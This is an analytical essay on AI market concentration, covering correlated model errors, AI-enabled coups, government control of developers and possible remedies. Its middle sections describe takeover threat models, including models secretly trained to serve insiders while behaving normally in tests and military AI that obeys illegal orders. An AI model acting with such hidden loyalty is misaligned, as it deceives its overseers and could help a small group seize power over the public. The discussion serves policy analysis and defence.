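The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) no longer has a section on concentration. Its section on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy, though the report still mentions that reliance on a few models can create single points of failure and that separate models can share faults. The omission reflects a decision to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it isn't evidence that the problem has become less serious.

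Relying on the same model can do harm even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose ten employers use AI to screen job applicants, and every model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable people. If all ten use the same model, 10% of suitable applicants can't get an interview with any of them. If five use one model and five use another, and the models' errors are unrelated, the figure falls to 1%. With five such models, it is one in 100,000.

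In practice, different developers' models make related errors, because developers train on similar data with similar methods. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Different models may also run in the same data centres. Keeping more developers in business therefore protects institutions less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest.

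*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes using thousands of specialised models instead of a few general ones. "Judge" models rate the others on qualities such as factual accuracy and legality, and a "router" uses the ratings to send each request to the most suitable model. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds routers. The paper cites an eighteenth-century theorem by Condorcet, which shows why independent judges can be more reliable together than alone. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when they all make the same mistakes. The router could also become a single point of failure.

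### How AI could help a small group seize power

The most serious worry about concentrated AI is that a few people could use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power have always needed help from many others. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part.
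2. AI that outperforms human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and administration could do much of their work, so a small group would need far fewer willing people.
3. The group could get AI that serves it in several ways. A head of state could openly deploy military AI that follows his orders even when they are illegal. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests. Or a few people could have exclusive use of AI far more capable than anyone else's.
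4. The group could then use its AI to take over military systems, build weapons of its own, or remove the checks on a government it already leads.

In a plot to seize power, only the exclusive use of far more capable AI requires a single leading developer. Rivals with similar models could help the authorities notice the plot and defend their networks. The lead has changed hands about every seven weeks in recent years, which leaves little time to exploit it. But Furman noted that the second-best model may not be good enough in cybersecurity and espionage, so even a short lead could matter. A developer could also have an unreleased model that outsiders don't know about.

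A head of state who wants obedient military AI needs only one willing supplier, which is easier to find when there are more developers. A coup using AI models secretly loyal to the plotters is also possible with several developers. Buying from several companies makes such a coup less likely only if no single company's systems are powerful enough to carry it out. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of having a secretly loyal model. If one company supplies all military AI, the plotters have a 1% chance of controlling it. If five companies supply equal shares and the plotters need more than half, their chance of success is about one in 100,000. If they need only one supplier's systems, it is 4.9%.

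The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI could replace the people whose cooperation is now needed. Armed forces can decline to give AI control of their weapons, and as long as soldiers and officials do most of the work, they can refuse orders. That protection depends on government decisions, and having more AI developers would do little to strengthen it.

### When a government wants control

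Having fewer developers could also make it easier for a government to take control of AI. When the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, it had to persuade only one company. Restricting one company's model would achieve little if nine others had similar models.

Suppose each developer has an independent 30% chance of complying with an improper demand. A government that wants exclusive control of the frontier needs all of them to comply. The chance of that is 9% with two developers and about six in a million with ten. But a government that needs just one willing supplier has a 51% chance of finding one among two developers and a 97% chance among ten. Having more developers therefore helps prevent a government monopoly on advanced AI but does little to prevent government misuse of it.

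A large company might find it easier than a small one to resist government pressure, because it has more money for lawyers and the government may depend on its products. But a company that supplies most of a government's AI could also put pressure on that government.

### What Amodei and Altman have said

In a podcast interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath, Amodei said that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, and that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". He thought it was partly chance that a few people ended up leading companies that may soon power much of the economy. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, also describes Amodei's warning, in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that trillion-dollar fortunes could give their owners too much political influence. Amodei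 and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

The pledge would reduce their fortunes but not their say over how Anthropic trains Claude and who can use it. Warning about the risks partly serves Anthropic's commercial interest, although Amodei says it doesn't, because investors and customers also learn from the warnings that the technology is extremely powerful. Still, his discomfort is more credible because he is criticising an arrangement that benefits him.

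Sam Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In October 2026 Altman rejected domination by a single developer, but he also refused to let OpenAI fall behind.

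### Possible remedies

Most remedies deal with only some of these dangers, and several make another one worse.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability, so that customers can move their data and agents between developers | Market power; also helps institutions leave a faulty model | Gives attackers more ways to steal data; an early standard can hold back better designs |
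| Limits on cloud lock-in | Market power of cloud companies | Data centres are harder to finance if customers commit for shorter periods |
| Public computing | Dependence on private companies | Public money, and more power for the state |
| Conditions on public spending | Market power and dependence | Fewer bidders and higher prices |
| Independent oversight inside labs | Political power | Slower research, and more people who could leak secrets |
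| Wider access to strong models | All three | More people who could misuse them |

Narayanan and Kapur want interoperability rules adopted soon, because they become harder to impose once customers are locked in. Gahntz also recommends them, partly because they would be useful in nearly all of his scenarios for the AI market. Interoperability rules would not help prevent a coup, however.

Cloud lock-in matters because the layers of the industry beneath AI products are more concentrated than the layers above, as Asoni and colleagues found. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban most charges for switching cloud provider. This could help developers that rent computing from their competitors, but they would still need another provider with enough chips.

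Governments can also use their own purchases to encourage competition. Tech Policy Press' *The path to a sovereign tech stack* argues that even JEDI, a single-winner Pentagon cloud contract, could have done so, because rivals would have made their services compatible with the winner's to compete for the next contract. That would have turned a private system into a public standard. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, so this was never tested. It would have been a risky way to reduce lock-in, since the winner would have had years to make itself hard to replace, and requiring compatibility in the contract would be safer.

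Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) proposes publicly accountable AI, with computing, data and models open to everyone. Building it would be a large task. The foundation's *Public AI Policy Brief* reports that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83% of which goes to American providers. The EU's maximum direct contribution to its AI gigafactories, €4.12 billion, equals about one week of that spending. AI Now Institute (2024) also raised the possibility that concentrating public technology investment on AI could create lock-in. If a government built its own frontier model, its leaders would no longer need a private company's cooperation to misuse one.

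Independent oversight targets the political danger more directly. Hassabis, like Altman, has endorsed the essay in which Amodei called for embedded evaluators, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But finding a secret loyalty in a model would probably require access to training data and records of who changed the model, and METR's evaluators at Anthropic can't see the design of the models. Apollo's work at OpenAI is about models that secretly act against their developers. A secretly loyal model might instead be doing what a senior person at the company wanted, so evaluators would need to report to someone outside the company.

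Releasing a model's weights would end its developer's exclusive control, but it would also make the model available to criminals. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent institutions, and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier. Sharing also makes a leak more likely. If twenty organisations could use a model without its safeguards and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak every year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 18% a year. Giving legislatures, courts and evaluators supervised access on the developer's own servers would be safer, but the developer could cut them off.
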